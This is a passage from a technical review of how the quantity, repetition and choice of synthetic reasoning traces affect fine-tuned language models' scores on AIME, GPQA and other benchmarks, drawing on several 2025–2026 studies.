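| LiveCodeBench | 40.7 | 43.7 | 64.5 | 1.0 | 5.8 |

The student scored 15% on AIME 2024 before training on any traces. As training data increased, its gain per doubling of the data shrank from 6.6 points to 4.1, but this seems to reflect having fewer errors left to fix more than a plateau. Each doubling removed about 11% of the remaining errors up to 100,000 examples and about 10% after that. The 11% figure is less certain because it relies on 12,000-example scores from a separate experiment, which probably used different training settings.

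Scores rise and fall unevenly as the data grows. LiveCodeBench scores barely changed between 12,000 and 100,000 examples and then jumped by 21 points. Guha and colleagues saw similar dips and jumps on other tests. They retrained and retested student models on the same data and found that chance did not fully explain them.

A different student gained at almost the same rate. In *On-Policy Distillation*, the AI company Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter base model, on OpenThoughts 3. The student reached 60% on AIME 2024 after 400,000 examples. After the first 50,000 to 100,000 examples, its score rose in a straight line when plotted against the number of examples on a logarithmic axis. By extending that line, Thinking Machines estimates that the student would need about 2 million examples to reach 70%, which works out to 4.3 points per doubling of the data.

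Only the 60% score was measured. The company warns that the trend could stall before reaching the projected 70%, and the dataset contains fewer than the 2 million examples that projection assumes. The Nanbeige LLM Lab independently got a similar score, 60.4%, when it trained the same base model on 500,000 examples from OpenThoughts 3 (*Nanbeige4-3B Technical Report*, 2025).

Going from 400,000 examples to 2 million would add ten points, so scores had not plateaued. But it would take four times as much training as the student had received so far, which is a good reason to look for a more efficient method, as Thinking Machines did.

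### Traces that use a calculator

*AgentMath* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2025) also trained Qwen3-8B-Base, but on traces in which the model can run Python code. Luo and colleagues cut traces from a newer version of DeepSeek-R1 into 3,000-token segments. DeepSeek-V3 then replaced the heavy calculations with short programs and predicted what each would print. Luo and colleagues ran the programs and replaced the predictions with the real output. The resulting examples average 16,900 tokens and about eight programs each.

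The training loss excludes program output, since the student never has to produce it. Whenever the student finishes a program during a test, generation pauses until the result is in the text.

With 2,000 examples, the student scored 27.2% on AIME 2024 and 21.1% on AIME 2025. With 300,000, it scored 78.4% and 72.2%. A separate experiment at 20,000 examples gives a point in between, which splits the growth into a steep part and a slower one:

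| Data | Student | Test | Examples | First and last score | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentMath | Qwen3-8B-Base | AIME 2024 | 2,000 to 20,000 | 27.2 → 60.5 | 10.0 |
| AgentMath | Qwen3-8B-Base | AIME 2025 | 2,000 to 20,000 | 21.1 → 53.3 | 9.7 |
| AgentMath | Qwen3-8B-Base | AIME 2024 | 20,000 to 300,000 | 60.5 → 78.4 | 4.6 |
| AgentMath | Qwen3-8B-Base | AIME 2025 | 20,000 to 300,000 | 53.3 → 72.2 | 4.8 |
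| OpenThoughts 3 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | 100,000 to 1.2 million | 54.3 → 69.0 | 4.1 |
| OpenThoughts 3 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AIME 2025 | 100,000 to 1.2 million | 41.0 → 53.3 | 3.4 |
| OpenThoughts 3 | Qwen3-8B-Base | AIME 2024 | 400,000 to 2 million (extrapolated) | 60 → 70 | 4.3 |

Longer training probably explains much of the steep part of the curve. Luo and colleagues report 6 epochs with batches of 512, so a student with 2,000 examples gets only about 23 training steps, compared with about 230 for 20,000 examples and 3,500 for 300,000. After 23 steps, a student has hardly begun to learn the format, so its low score is weak evidence of what 2,000 examples can teach.

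The slower part of the curve is more informative, and it agrees well with the OpenThoughts results. Python accounts for little, if any, of the curve's height. At 20,000 examples, a student trained on the original text-only traces scored 57.1% on AIME 2024, about three points lower. Leaked test problems probably don't explain the growth either, because Luo and colleagues filtered their data against both exams and the two scores rose by almost exactly the same amount.

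### Why successive releases exaggerate the effect of size

The OpenThoughts project published four datasets in turn, and the scores of their 7-billion-parameter students look like a spectacular scaling curve:

| Student | Examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-Stratos-7B | 17,000 | 14.3 | 12.7 | 31.8 |
| OpenThinker-7B | 114,000 | 29.3 | 25.3 | 44.1 |
| OpenThinker2-7B | 1 million | 60.7 | 38.7 | 47.0 |
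| OpenThinker3-7B | 1.2 million | 69.0 | 53.3 | 53.7 |

From the first release to the last, AIME 2024 scores rise by 8.9 points per doubling of dataset size, about twice the rate within OpenThoughts 3. Size can't be the main reason, because the last release is only 20% larger than the one before, or about a quarter of a doubling, yet AIME 2025 scores rose by 14.6 points. At that rate, a full doubling would add 56 points.

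The recipe changed with each release. The third drew on many more sources of questions, and the fourth used a new teacher, stricter selection of questions and 16 responses per question. The effect of these changes is clearest with small datasets. A student trained on 12,000 examples from the newest recipe scored 34.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 29.3% for 114,000 examples from the older recipe. Guha and colleagues also trained a student on 1.4 million examples from another public dataset, and it scored only 28.3%.

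Other groups found similar gaps with dataset size held constant. In the *Nanbeige4-3B Technical Report*, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 37.9%, 50.0% or 60.4% on AIME 2024, depending on which of three public datasets supplied its 500,000 training examples. The 22.5-point spread is about what five doublings would add at the rates above. Luo and colleagues scored 35.3% with their first 20,000 tool-using traces and 60.5% after repairing the formatting, replacing programs that didn't run, adding debugging examples and masking the program output in the loss.

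A comparison of different releases is poor evidence about the effect of dataset size. It can make scores seem to grow faster with size than they do, or produce a false plateau if a developer enlarges a dataset by adding worse examples. The 65% plateau on hard AIME problems has the same weakness because it came from comparing models with different training data.

### New questions, new answers or more training?

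Even within one recipe, "more data" can mean new questions, more responses to the same questions, or longer training. OpenThoughts 3 has 16 responses to each question, so its 1.2 million examples cover only about 75,000 questions. A random sample of 100,000 examples would include about three quarters of those questions. Most of the student model's gain beyond 100,000 examples, nearly 15 points on AIME 2024, must therefore have come from more responses to questions already in the sample or from longer training.

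AgentMath, by contrast, removed duplicate problems before generating solutions, so almost every added example brings a new problem. Its gain per doubling of the data is only slightly higher. The student and teacher models differ between the experiments, so this is weak evidence that new questions matter little. Still, it suggests that a shortage of hard questions need not stop scores from rising at this scale.

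A shortage would matter more to someone who wanted a hundred million examples. *CogAtom* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) tries to make olympiad-level problems from easier material. GPT-4o broke 9,403 existing problems, many from school-level collections, into about 44,000 small pieces of reasoning. The researchers linked pieces that occurred in the same solution, then took random walks through the network, favouring the less common links. A model then wrote each new problem from ten pieces, because the researchers estimate that olympiad problems typically need 8 to 12 core ideas. By their assessment, the new problems closely match AIME in difficulty. The network allows a practically unlimited number of combinations, but that doesn't guarantee that a student model would still learn anything new after a hundred million problems.

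Training time is harder to rule out as an explanation for the gains, because it grew along with the data in the OpenThoughts, AgentMath and Thinking Machines experiments. Their curves therefore can't show how much of the improvement a student model would have achieved by training more times on fewer examples.

The training method can also affect how scores change with more data. Thinking Machines repeated their run with LoRA, which reduces the resources needed for training by freezing the model's own parameters and training a small set of additional ones. On the same traces, the LoRA student trailed the fully fine-tuned one by 13%. The small set of trainable parameters was the limit, but anyone who had tried only LoRA might have concluded that adding data was becoming less useful.

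### Thirty-five million examples

The largest experiment is in the *Nanbeige4-3B Technical Report*. The laboratory fine-tuned its own 3-billion-parameter base model on datasets ranging from 500,000 to 35 million examples, or about six doublings. About half of the material was mathematics, 30% science and 20% code. The researchers kept this mix and the overall quality constant as they increased the number of examples.

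One team reports that scores on AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond kept improving substantially "without a clear early saturation point". They contrast this with other reports in which tens or hundreds of thousands of good examples were enough, and they trained their released model on roughly 30 million.

This is the strongest evidence against an early plateau, partly because the student's pre-training data already included synthetic question-and-answer pairs and long reasoning traces, so one might expect it to need less fine-tuning than other models. The student is also small, and if a 3-billion-parameter model can still improve after millions of traces, a plateau at a few hundred thousand is unlikely to be a general property of small students.

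However, a curve with no clear early saturation can still be slowing down, and a gain of one or two points per doubling at the largest data sizes would fit that description. Like the other sweeps, this one probably gave the students with more data more training. It doesn't show that AIME scores keep growing by four points per doubling up to 35 million examples, and it doesn't justify extending the rates above that far.

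Results from other developers make continued growth plausible. Luo and colleagues' comparison of published models lists NVIDIA's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B at 84.7% on AIME 2024 and 78.2% on AIME 2025. It started from the same chat model as OpenThinker3-7B but had more data and a stronger teacher, so its lead doesn't isolate the effect of data size. Still, it shows that SFT can take this chat model above 69%.

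### How long could a plateau stay hidden?

Miller's formula for the uncertainty of a single score extends to gains. The standard error of the difference between two students is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathrm{Var}(x)\,(1-\rho) + 2\,\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]/k}{n}}$$

Here n is the number of problems, k is the number of attempts at each, and ρ is the correlation between the two students' chances of solving the same problem. As before, x is the chance of solving a problem, and σ² is the variance of a single attempt.

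Guha and colleagues averaged ten attempts per problem. If each model's chances of solving the problems are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the standard error of the difference between two models' scores is 4.1 points when their chances have a correlation of 0.9, and 6.2 points when the correlation is 0.5. Luo and colleagues averaged 32 attempts, which lowers these figures to 3.0 and 5.6. Student models whose training sets differ 12-fold in size are probably less alike than models at neighbouring points on a scaling curve, so the higher figure in each pair is safer to use.

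By that standard, the gains over the whole range are real. Between 100,000 and 1.2 million examples, OpenThoughts 3 gained 14.7 points on AIME 2024 and 12.3 on AIME 2025, both about twice the standard error or more. AgentMath's gains between 20,000 and 300,000 examples are more than three times the standard error.

A single doubling is too little to show a plateau. If the OpenThoughts student had stopped improving at 600,000 examples, its score at 1.2 million would be about four points lower than expected from the earlier rate, which is less than one standard error. A plateau would have to last for about three more doublings, up to roughly 10 million examples, to be convincing. Testing on four exams instead of one would halve the standard error and cut this to about one and a half doublings, and it would be much cheaper than making another 9 million traces.

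Tests of other long tasks can be larger. In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter coding model on about 60,000 records of other models repairing real software. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks from public code repositories. A repair counts as successful only if the repository's tests pass. The original model solved 6.2% of the tasks and the trained model solved 57.8%, although the two models were run with different software.

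Even with 500 tasks, an apparent levelling-off between 50,000 and 60,000 examples would be weak evidence of a plateau. That step is only a quarter of a doubling, so a score still climbing at five points per doubling would rise by 1.3 points. With one attempt per task, the standard error of the difference would be nearly 3 points. Reinforcement learning later raised this student's score from 57.8% to 61.4%, so 57.8% was not the most it could achieve.

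Some plateaus could also come from the limit on response length during testing. Guha and colleagues cut off every response at 32,768 tokens. Luo and colleagues allowed 96,000 and found that, after fine-tuning, their student model often wrote more than 32,000 tokens on complex problems and more than 64,000 on some of the hardest. A student that needs 40,000 tokens to solve a problem will fail it under the shorter limit, no matter how many examples it was trained on.

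### The curves that do go flat

Guha and colleagues report that scores on MATH500 and AMC 2023 are saturating by the largest size. The obvious explanation for AMC is that its score, 93.5%, is close to the maximum. MATH500 is a little harder to explain, because its score stalls at 90% even though the remaining 10% of its problems are easier than most AIME problems.

The marking program is a likely reason the score stayed at 90%. Guha and colleagues marked one earlier student's MATH500 answers with two programs and got 84.4% and 89.0%. If the stricter program also rejects some correct answers from the newest student, the highest score that student can reach in practice is well below 100%. Qwen3-8B-Base reached 95.0% in the *Nanbeige4-3B Technical Report* after training on less than half of OpenThoughts 3, which also suggests that the data did not limit the score to 90%.

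GPQA Diamond is a better candidate for a real plateau. The OpenThoughts student's score rose from 51.0% to 53.7% as its training data grew 12-fold, and it remained far below the scores of the best models. The standard error of the 2.7-point gain is about 3 points, so the score may have stopped rising, or it may still be gaining as much as 2.5 points each time the data doubles. Growth at the AIME rate would have added about 14 points, which the results rule out.

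But this flattening looks like a limit of OpenThoughts 3 rather than of synthetic data in general. Only 8% of the dataset is science, and a student model is unlikely to learn much chemistry from contest mathematics. The Nanbeige student, which had a far larger share of science in its data, kept improving on the same test. Another 7-billion-parameter student in Guha and colleagues' comparison, trained on 350,000 examples, scored 58.9%, so a model of that size can score higher than 53.7%.

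Humanity's Last Exam has the flattest curve. Guha and colleagues used 512 of its multiple-choice questions, which come from specialists in many subjects. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 12.7% before any training on traces and 10.2% after 1.2 million examples. None of the eight reasoning models in their comparison beat the original chat model. More of the same data didn't help, but the curve never rose, so it doesn't show gains running out. The student models may have been guessing at every data size because they lacked specialist knowledge that neither the contest problems nor the small science portion supplied.

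## Can a small dataset repeated many times replace a large one?

A small dataset repeated many times can only partly replace a large one. When training is short, student models learn much more from a few thousand reasoning traces seen many times than from 51,200 traces seen once. But one pass is too little training to get the full benefit of the larger dataset. When students train for enough passes, new traces from a strong teacher still raise their scores by roughly four or five points each time the number of traces doubles.

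### A thousand chosen traces

Two papers from early 2025 argued that a small dataset is enough even for hard mathematics. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources and had a Gemini model write a reasoning trace for each. They removed badly formatted examples and any question that either of two Qwen chat models could solve, which left about 24,500. They then repeatedly picked a subject at random and drew a question from it, favouring questions with long traces, until they had 1,000 examples covering 50 subjects.

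The student model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, improved from 26.7% to 50.0% on AIME 2024 after 26 minutes of training on 16 GPUs. Its score rose to 56.7% when the software extended its reasoning during testing by suppressing the end marker and adding the word "Wait". The model then often found a mistake in its work.

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the same student and chose even harder problems. From a pool of tens of millions, they dropped those that a 7-billion-parameter math model could solve in a few attempts, then kept only problems that even DeepSeek-R1 often failed. A later version of the dataset contains the 800 questions with the best-written traces. Training on it raised the student's AIME 2024 score from 16.5%, by their measurement, to 63.3%.

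The student trained on 800 examples averaged 78.1% over a range of tests. The same model averaged 58.3% after training on 114,000 OpenThoughts examples and 32.3% after training on 100,000 from NuminaMath, a collection of competition problems. The NuminaMath result is weak evidence about the effect of dataset size, because that dataset contains short solutions rather than reasoning traces. Training on them lowered the student's average from 49.9% to 32.3%.

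Both groups credit pre-training. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the model had already seen a great deal of reasoning and that 1,000 examples only activate the ability, much as Zhou and colleagues proposed for chat. Ye and colleagues add that the examples must show the model how to apply its knowledge through long, careful reasoning. To test the role of pre-training, they trained Qwen1.5-32B-Chat on the same examples. This older model has the same architecture but saw less mathematics and code in pre-training, and it scored 9.2% on AIME 2024.

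That is good evidence that a small dataset works only on a model that already knows a lot of mathematics. It doesn't settle whether more data would help such a model further. In their October 2026 survey, Yu and colleagues conclude that the structure and quality of reasoning data matter more than its scale, citing both of these papers and another in which ten examples were enough for a substantial improvement. But their discussion of quantity leaves out the experiments that increased the amount of data furthest, such as Nanbeige4-3B's, which went up to 35 million examples. They also warn elsewhere that many findings about reasoning data are only correlational.

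### What happened when they added more?

Both groups also trained students on more than their chosen thousand or so:

| Training data | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1, random choice | 1,000 | 36.7 | 90.6 |
| s1, careful choice | 1,000 | 50.0 | 93.0 |
| s1, everything | 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 |
| LIMO, top 400 | 400 | 57.5 | 94.8 |
| LIMO, top 800 | 800 | 63.3 | 95.6 |
| LIMO, top 2,000 | 2,000 | 69.6 | 95.8 |

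In Ye and colleagues' experiments, the AIME score rose 6.3 points between 800 and 2,000 examples, or 4.8 points per doubling, slightly faster than the OpenThoughts 3 student improved between 100,000 and 1.2 million examples. They see an early plateau because the score rose only 0.9 points from 800 to 1,200 examples, but that step is little more than half a doubling. The 6.3-point gain probably understates the value of more data, since they added the best examples first. A gain of six points on 30 problems could be chance, but these results don't suggest that growth stopped at 800 examples.

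The s1 results are harder to interpret. The model trained on the full dataset scored 3.3 points higher than the one trained on 1,000 selected examples, but the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from a loss of 13 points to a gain of 20. The full dataset is nearly six doublings larger, so the effect per doubling could be anything from a decline to a gain of 3.4 points. The model trained on the full dataset also scored 17 points higher than one trained on 1,000 random examples.

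Careful selection therefore gave most of the benefit of 58,000 extra examples in this test, and it cut training from 394 processor-hours to 7. It didn't reduce the amount of data that had to be generated, because Gemini had to produce all 59,000 traces before anyone could choose among them. Muennighoff and colleagues also note that DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size, trained on 800,000 examples, scored 72.6%. They leave open whether 1,000 examples could match it.

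### The same number of steps, divided differently

Developers tend to repeat small datasets more than large ones. The LIMO team trained its student models for 15 epochs, while the Olmo 3 team trained for two epochs on more than 2 million examples. Kopiczko and colleagues tested how much of a small dataset's success comes from repetition.

They trained three base models, Olmo3-7B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, on traces covering mathematics, code, instruction-following and conversation. The datasets ranged from 200 to 51,200 examples and the training from 1 to 256 epochs, with a separate student for each combination. Each step used one example, and no student got more than 51,200 steps. These are the average scores on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond for students that used all 51,200:

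| Epochs | Examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Training tokens predicted correctly, Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 | 75.7 |
| 2 | 25,600 | 22.6 | 18.9 | 16.2 | 78.8 |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6 | 25.4 | 21.8 | 84.1 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 | 92.2 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 | 98.0 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 | 100.0 |
| 64 | 800 | 38.9 | 34.4 | 18.7 | 100.0 |
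| 128 | 400 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 | 100.0 |

Olmo3-7B more than doubled its score with 1/32 of the examples. The learning rate can't explain this, because Kopiczko and colleagues chose it to suit the run with one epoch on 51,200 examples, a choice that should have favoured the large dataset.

The gains stop at about the point where the student has memorized its training traces, meaning that its top guess for nearly every next token is right. Qwen3-4B reaches that point first, after 8 to 16 epochs, and then loses more than half of its score as the dataset shrinks further. Qwen3-8B loses seven points. Either the extra repetition or the lack of variety could have caused these losses, since each row of the table changes both.

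These students are badly overfitted by the usual measure, because their loss on held-out traces rose even as their test scores improved. They also forgot less general knowledge than students that saw more examples once, judging by MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Kopiczko and colleagues have no firm explanation and call finding one an open problem. A follow-up, *Less Data, Faster Training* (2026), attributes the faster learning to sampling biases, the accidental ways a small sample differs from the whole. If repetition mainly makes learning faster, its advantage should shrink once students using the larger dataset have trained long enough too.

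### Learning to stop

Much of the contrast comes from something simpler than mathematics. Olmo3-7B students with one epoch finished only 24% of their attempts within the limit of 30,000 tokens, while those with 32 epochs finished about 89%. An unfinished attempt has no final answer and counts as wrong, so

$$\text{score} = \text{share of attempts finished} \times \text{share of finished attempts that are correct}$$

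Kopiczko and colleagues give both parts for Olmo3-7B on GPQA Diamond, from an evaluation whose totals differ a little from their main results:

| Epochs | Examples | Attempts finished | Correct among finished | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 30.8 | 43.0 | 13.3 |
| 4 | 12,800 | 61.6 | 45.7 | 28.2 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 98.6 | 40.6 | 40.0 |

The score tripled, although finished answers were no more likely to be right. Nearly all of the measured gain on this test came from learning to finish answers. If the one-epoch student had finished as often as the 16-epoch student and kept its 43% accuracy on finished answers, it would have scored 42%. That estimate is probably too high, because a student is more likely to finish the easier questions, so the 16-epoch student may also have improved at science.

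There is no such breakdown for AIME. On the 2024 exam, the share of problems that Olmo3-7B solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 47% after 1 epoch to 80% after 16 epochs. Some of that gain may come from finishing more attempts rather than from new ability, since a student that finishes only a quarter of its attempts has about four real chances at a problem instead of 16. An easy way to find out how much comes from better mathematical ability would be to make every student give its best guess at the token limit, as Muennighoff and colleagues did in some of their tests.

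One epoch isn't enough to teach a student model to stop generating, which is odd because every training trace ends within 10,000 tokens, and students trained for one epoch saw as many endings (51,200) as those trained on repeated traces. Repeating the same endings apparently teaches stopping better than showing new ones, at least early in training.

### More passes or more examples?

Because of the cap on steps, no student trained on the 51,200 examples twice. The experiment therefore can't show how the largest dataset would have done with 16 passes, and it didn't directly test datasets of a million examples.

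A second experiment comes closer to an answer. Kopiczko and colleagues had two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, write traces for the same collection of math problems, and used Olmo3-7B as the student. They report results for 6,400 steps and for 25,600. A developer who can afford four times as much training can spend it on more passes over the same examples or on the same number of passes over four times as many. With the 8-billion-parameter teacher, the average scores on the same three tests were:

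| Starting point | Score at 6,400 steps | Four times the passes | Four times the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,400 examples, 1 pass | 10.6 | 24.1 | 13.3 |
| 3,200 examples, 2 passes | 17.3 | 33.3 | 18.5 |
| 1,600 examples, 4 passes | 22.1 | 35.5 | 24.1 |
| 800 examples, 8 passes | 25.4 | 30.1 | 33.3 |
| 400 examples, 16 passes | 26.1 | – | 35.5 |

Repetition is clearly the better use of the extra steps up to four passes, but new examples are better from eight passes on. At 16 passes, going from 400 examples to 1,600 added 9.4 points, or 4.7 per doubling, close to the AIME rates in the much larger experiments. With a single pass, quadrupling the data added only 2.7 points, so someone who had tested only one pass would have concluded that more data hardly helps.

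After 25,600 steps, the student trained on 1,600 examples for 16 passes scored 35.5%, and the one trained on 800 examples for 32 passes scored 30.1%. Both trained for the same number of steps, so longer training doesn't explain the advantage of new examples here.

With the weaker teacher, however, more examples barely helped. At 16 passes, its student scored 20.6% with 400 examples and 20.8% with 1,600. Using the best combination of passes and examples each time, four times the steps raised the share of problems that the student solved at least once from 55.0% to 66.6% with the stronger teacher, but lowered it from 54.0% to 49.5% with the weaker one. The student seems to have learned all it could from the weaker teacher, a 0.6-billion-parameter model, after a few hundred traces. So a real plateau can appear very early, but it depends on the teacher and student, and a better teacher can move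 it.

### Wrong answers and few questions

Whether the final answers in the training data are right doesn't seem to matter much, which fits the idea that students mostly learn how to work through a problem. Kopiczko and colleagues sorted the stronger teacher's traces by whether the final answer was right and trained separate students on each group. After 16 epochs, the students trained on wrong answers scored 40.0% on AIME 2024, 33.3% on AIME 2025 and 29.3% on GPQA. Those trained on right answers scored 37.3%, 34.2% and 23.4%. One possible reason wrong answers led to higher scores on AIME 2024 and GPQA is that they came from harder problems.

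Yu, Liang and colleagues (October 2026) found much the same with other models in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*. They had Qwen3-4B answer 3,000 problems 16 times each, which gave 22,222 right answers and 25,778 wrong ones. Across several students and five mathematics tests, students trained on the wrong answers reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on the right ones. The students didn't simply memorize the errors. After training on wrong answers, Qwen3-4B-Base got 34.6% of the same problems right, 21.5 points more than before training.

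Next, they varied the number of questions while keeping the number of sampled answers at about 64,000. Students did about as well with 500 questions answered 128 times each as with 16,000 questions answered four times each. This repetition differs from Kopiczko's because each of the 128 answers is new text. The result supports using 16 responses per question in OpenThoughts 3, but it doesn't show that a student can do without tens of thousands of traces.

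The most direct evidence that fine-tuning draws out existing ability comes from easy problems. Yu and colleagues picked 444 problems that Qwen3-8B-Base could already solve in at least seven of eight attempts, then trained the model on many traces for them. It improved almost as much as it did with traces for 3,000 random problems. It can't have learned many new facts from problems it could already solve. But the traces were fairly short, averaging about 1,300 tokens in the main dataset, and most of the tests were easier than AIME, so the result may not carry over to problems the model never solves.

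Some of the studies that Yu and colleagues review find that SFT changes only the form of a model's answers, while others find that it increases the number of problems a model can solve at least once in many attempts. Even if SFT changes only the form, a thousand examples may not be enough, because a student model may need many more to reliably solve problems it already solves sometimes, as the Xwin-Math student models did.

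### Was every point on the curve trained long enough?

Too little training can distort a scaling curve. With a fixed number of epochs, the smallest datasets get so few steps that the curve can look too steep. With a single pass, all the scores are too low, and the curve can look almost flat. A comparison of dataset sizes is therefore hard to interpret unless each student trained until further passes stopped helping. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest training until the student predicts nearly all of its training tokens correctly. The share of test attempts that reach an answer is also worth checking.

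A model can still be undertrained after many epochs on a small dataset, because each epoch has few training steps. Yu and colleagues trained on their smallest datasets for 15 epochs so that the students would converge. With 512 correct traces, adding five wrong traces for each correct one raised Qwen3-1.7B-Base's average from 20.4% to 26.4%. But if they used their usual batch size of 128, the student trained on the correct traces alone took 60 steps, while the student trained on both kinds took 360. Some of the six-point gain may have come from the extra steps, as with the 500-trace threshold for medium AIME problems.

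Scores on tests outside the training subject may take even longer to improve. According to *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), they can fall at first and then recover as training continues, so a student model whose training stops early can seem unable to apply what it learned to other subjects. But Yu and colleagues also cite a study in which such scores rose and then fell.

The large sweeps in mathematics and reasoning mostly used three to six epochs. Olmo3-7B gained 11 points when it went from 4 epochs to 16, even with only a quarter as many examples, so students in those sweeps might also have gained from more passes. The number of passes needed could be quite different with larger batches and higher learning rates. A comparison of, say, 50,000 and a million traces from one strong teacher would settle the question, if both students were trained until extra passes stopped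 helping. The 16-pass results suggest that the student with a million traces would do better.

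## Does it matter which examples are added?

The choice of examples matters a great deal, and sometimes determines whether adding data improves the model at all. A student model can stop improving because the new examples repeat the old ones, while an identical model keeps improving on more varied data. Using harder problems or a better-suited teacher model can help as much as doubling the data. Removing wrong answers, however, has usually made little difference.

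### Running out of questions

Chan and colleagues produced the clearest example of a plateau due to repetition. They started from 100, 1,000 or 7,500 GSM8K questions and built datasets of up to 100,000 examples from new answers, reworded questions or new questions. These are the GSM8K scores of their student, Llama 2 7B Chat:

| Starting questions | Method | 1,000 examples | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
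| 100 | new answers | 25.9 | 32.8 | 32.1 |
| 100 | reworded questions | 27.5 | 37.7 | 41.7 |
| 100 | new questions | 26.8 | 40.3 | 53.5 |
| 1,000 | new answers | 30.1 | 47.5 | 52.7 |
| 1,000 | reworded questions | 28.4 | 48.2 | 58.5 |
| 1,000 | new questions | 30.5 | 48.9 | 64.1 |
| 7,500 | new answers | 29.6 | 52.8 | 65.8 |
| 7,500 | reworded questions | 31.1 | 50.5 | 67.6 |
| 7,500 | new questions | 27.8 | 53.1 | 68.2 |

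With 100 starting questions and only new answers, the score plateaued far below the teacher's 94.6% and was no higher at 100,000 examples than at 10,000. Over the same range, adding new questions raised the score by 13 points, or about four per doubling, and so did adding new answers to 7,500 questions. Every student trained for three epochs, so training length doesn't explain the differences at any given dataset size.

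Adding more answers to the same questions can lower scores. On Spider, a test of turning questions into database queries, the score fell from 49.3% with 10,000 examples to 40.7% with 100,000 when the added examples were new answers to the same 100 questions. With new questions, the score reached 71.2%.

Chan and colleagues describe the effect with a formula in which each further example from the same starting question is worth less than the last. It replaces the size of the dataset with an effective size:

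$$D_{\text{eff}} = S + S R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-Q/(S R^{*})}\right)$$

S is the number of starting questions, Q is the number of examples made from them, and R\* sets how slowly the value of those examples fades. As Q grows, the exponential term vanishes and the effective size approaches S(1 + R\*). For GSM8K, the fitted R\* is 27 for new answers, 79 for reworded questions and 386 for new questions modelled on the starting ones. With 100 starting questions, the effective size therefore can't exceed about 2,800 examples for new answers or 38,700 for new questions. With 7,500 starting questions, the limit for new answers is 210,000, which is more than the experiment used.

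These limits are rough. When a score fell at a larger budget, Chan and colleagues also replaced it with the best score from a smaller budget before fitting, so the formula can't reproduce a decline like the one on Spider.

### From copied questions to recombined concepts

New questions can also repeat one another. Qin and colleagues tried to prevent this with SynthLLM, which gets questions from web documents in three ways.

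The simplest generator has a model copy out any questions it finds in a document and then write similar ones. When a document contains few questions, the model has few examples to follow and produces many duplicates. At five questions per document, about 2.3 million questions remained after Qin and colleagues removed duplicates and overlaps with the tests.

A second generator has the model list the topics and key concepts in the document, such as curvature and the arc length of a curve. The model then picks a few at random and writes an exercise that combines them, with the document as reference. Ten concepts make 120 sets of three, so a page can yield many more questions than it contains. This generator produced 2.6 million questions from the same documents, after the same clean-up.

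The third generator combines concepts from different documents. Qin and colleagues built a network like MathScale's, but from web documents. It contains about 32,000 topics and 200,000 key concepts. A random walk collects two or three topics and four or five key concepts, favouring those that often appear together. The software then finds the two documents that best match the collected concepts, and the model writes a question from those. A walk through probability and geometry, for instance, might lead to a question about the chance that three random points form an obtuse triangle.

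Qin and colleagues tested how far each method could stretch limited material. They generated 25 to 150 questions from each of 2,000 documents, for datasets of 50,000 to 300,000 questions. For comparison, they extracted about 6,500 questions from the same documents and expanded those to 300,000 in two common ways, by rewording them and by using personas. Personas are short descriptions of imaginary people that prompt the model to write a different version of a question.

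LLaMA-3.1-8B student models stopped improving on the reworded and persona data as the datasets grew. With both methods of recombining concepts, scores were still rising at 300,000 examples. Each extracted question had to supply about 46 variants, so the plateau for extracted questions resembles the one for 100 GSM8K questions. Qin and colleagues also used an embedding model, which turns text into numbers, to compare the meanings of 50 questions from each document. Questions from recombined concepts were less similar to one another than extracted questions were.

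The choice of generator matters much less when documents are plentiful. With all 520,000 documents and three to five questions per document or concept sample, the 3-billion-parameter student averaged 37.8% over six tests with extracted questions, 39.6% with concepts from one document and 40.3% with the network. The 1-billion-parameter student did slightly worse with concepts from one document than with extraction. Similarly, Chan and colleagues' three methods finished within 2.4 points of each other with 7,500 starting questions.

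### More questions or more answers?

A developer who runs short of questions can have the teacher answer each one several times. Studies disagree about how well this works.

Ding, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing LLM Reasoning Capability via Scalable Question Synthesis from Scratch*, argue for more questions. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter math models on 15,000 problems without solutions, so that the models learned to write questions instead of answering them. They then trained the models to favour questions that another model had rewritten to be harder or more clearly solvable. They filtered out questions that were unsolvable, too easy or not in English. The resulting dataset, ScaleQuest, has a million examples and cost about $680 in computing.

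Ding and colleagues found that their LLaMA-3-8B student kept improving on OlympiadBench as they added ScaleQuest data, while students trained on other datasets levelled off. One of those datasets, DART-Math, has many correct answers to a small number of questions, and they attribute its limited gains to having too few questions.

The teacher model could also be responsible. DART-Math's answers came from a model that scored 52.4% on MATH, and the LLaMA-3-8B student reached 46.6%, which left it only about six points behind its teacher. ScaleQuest's teacher scored 73.1%.

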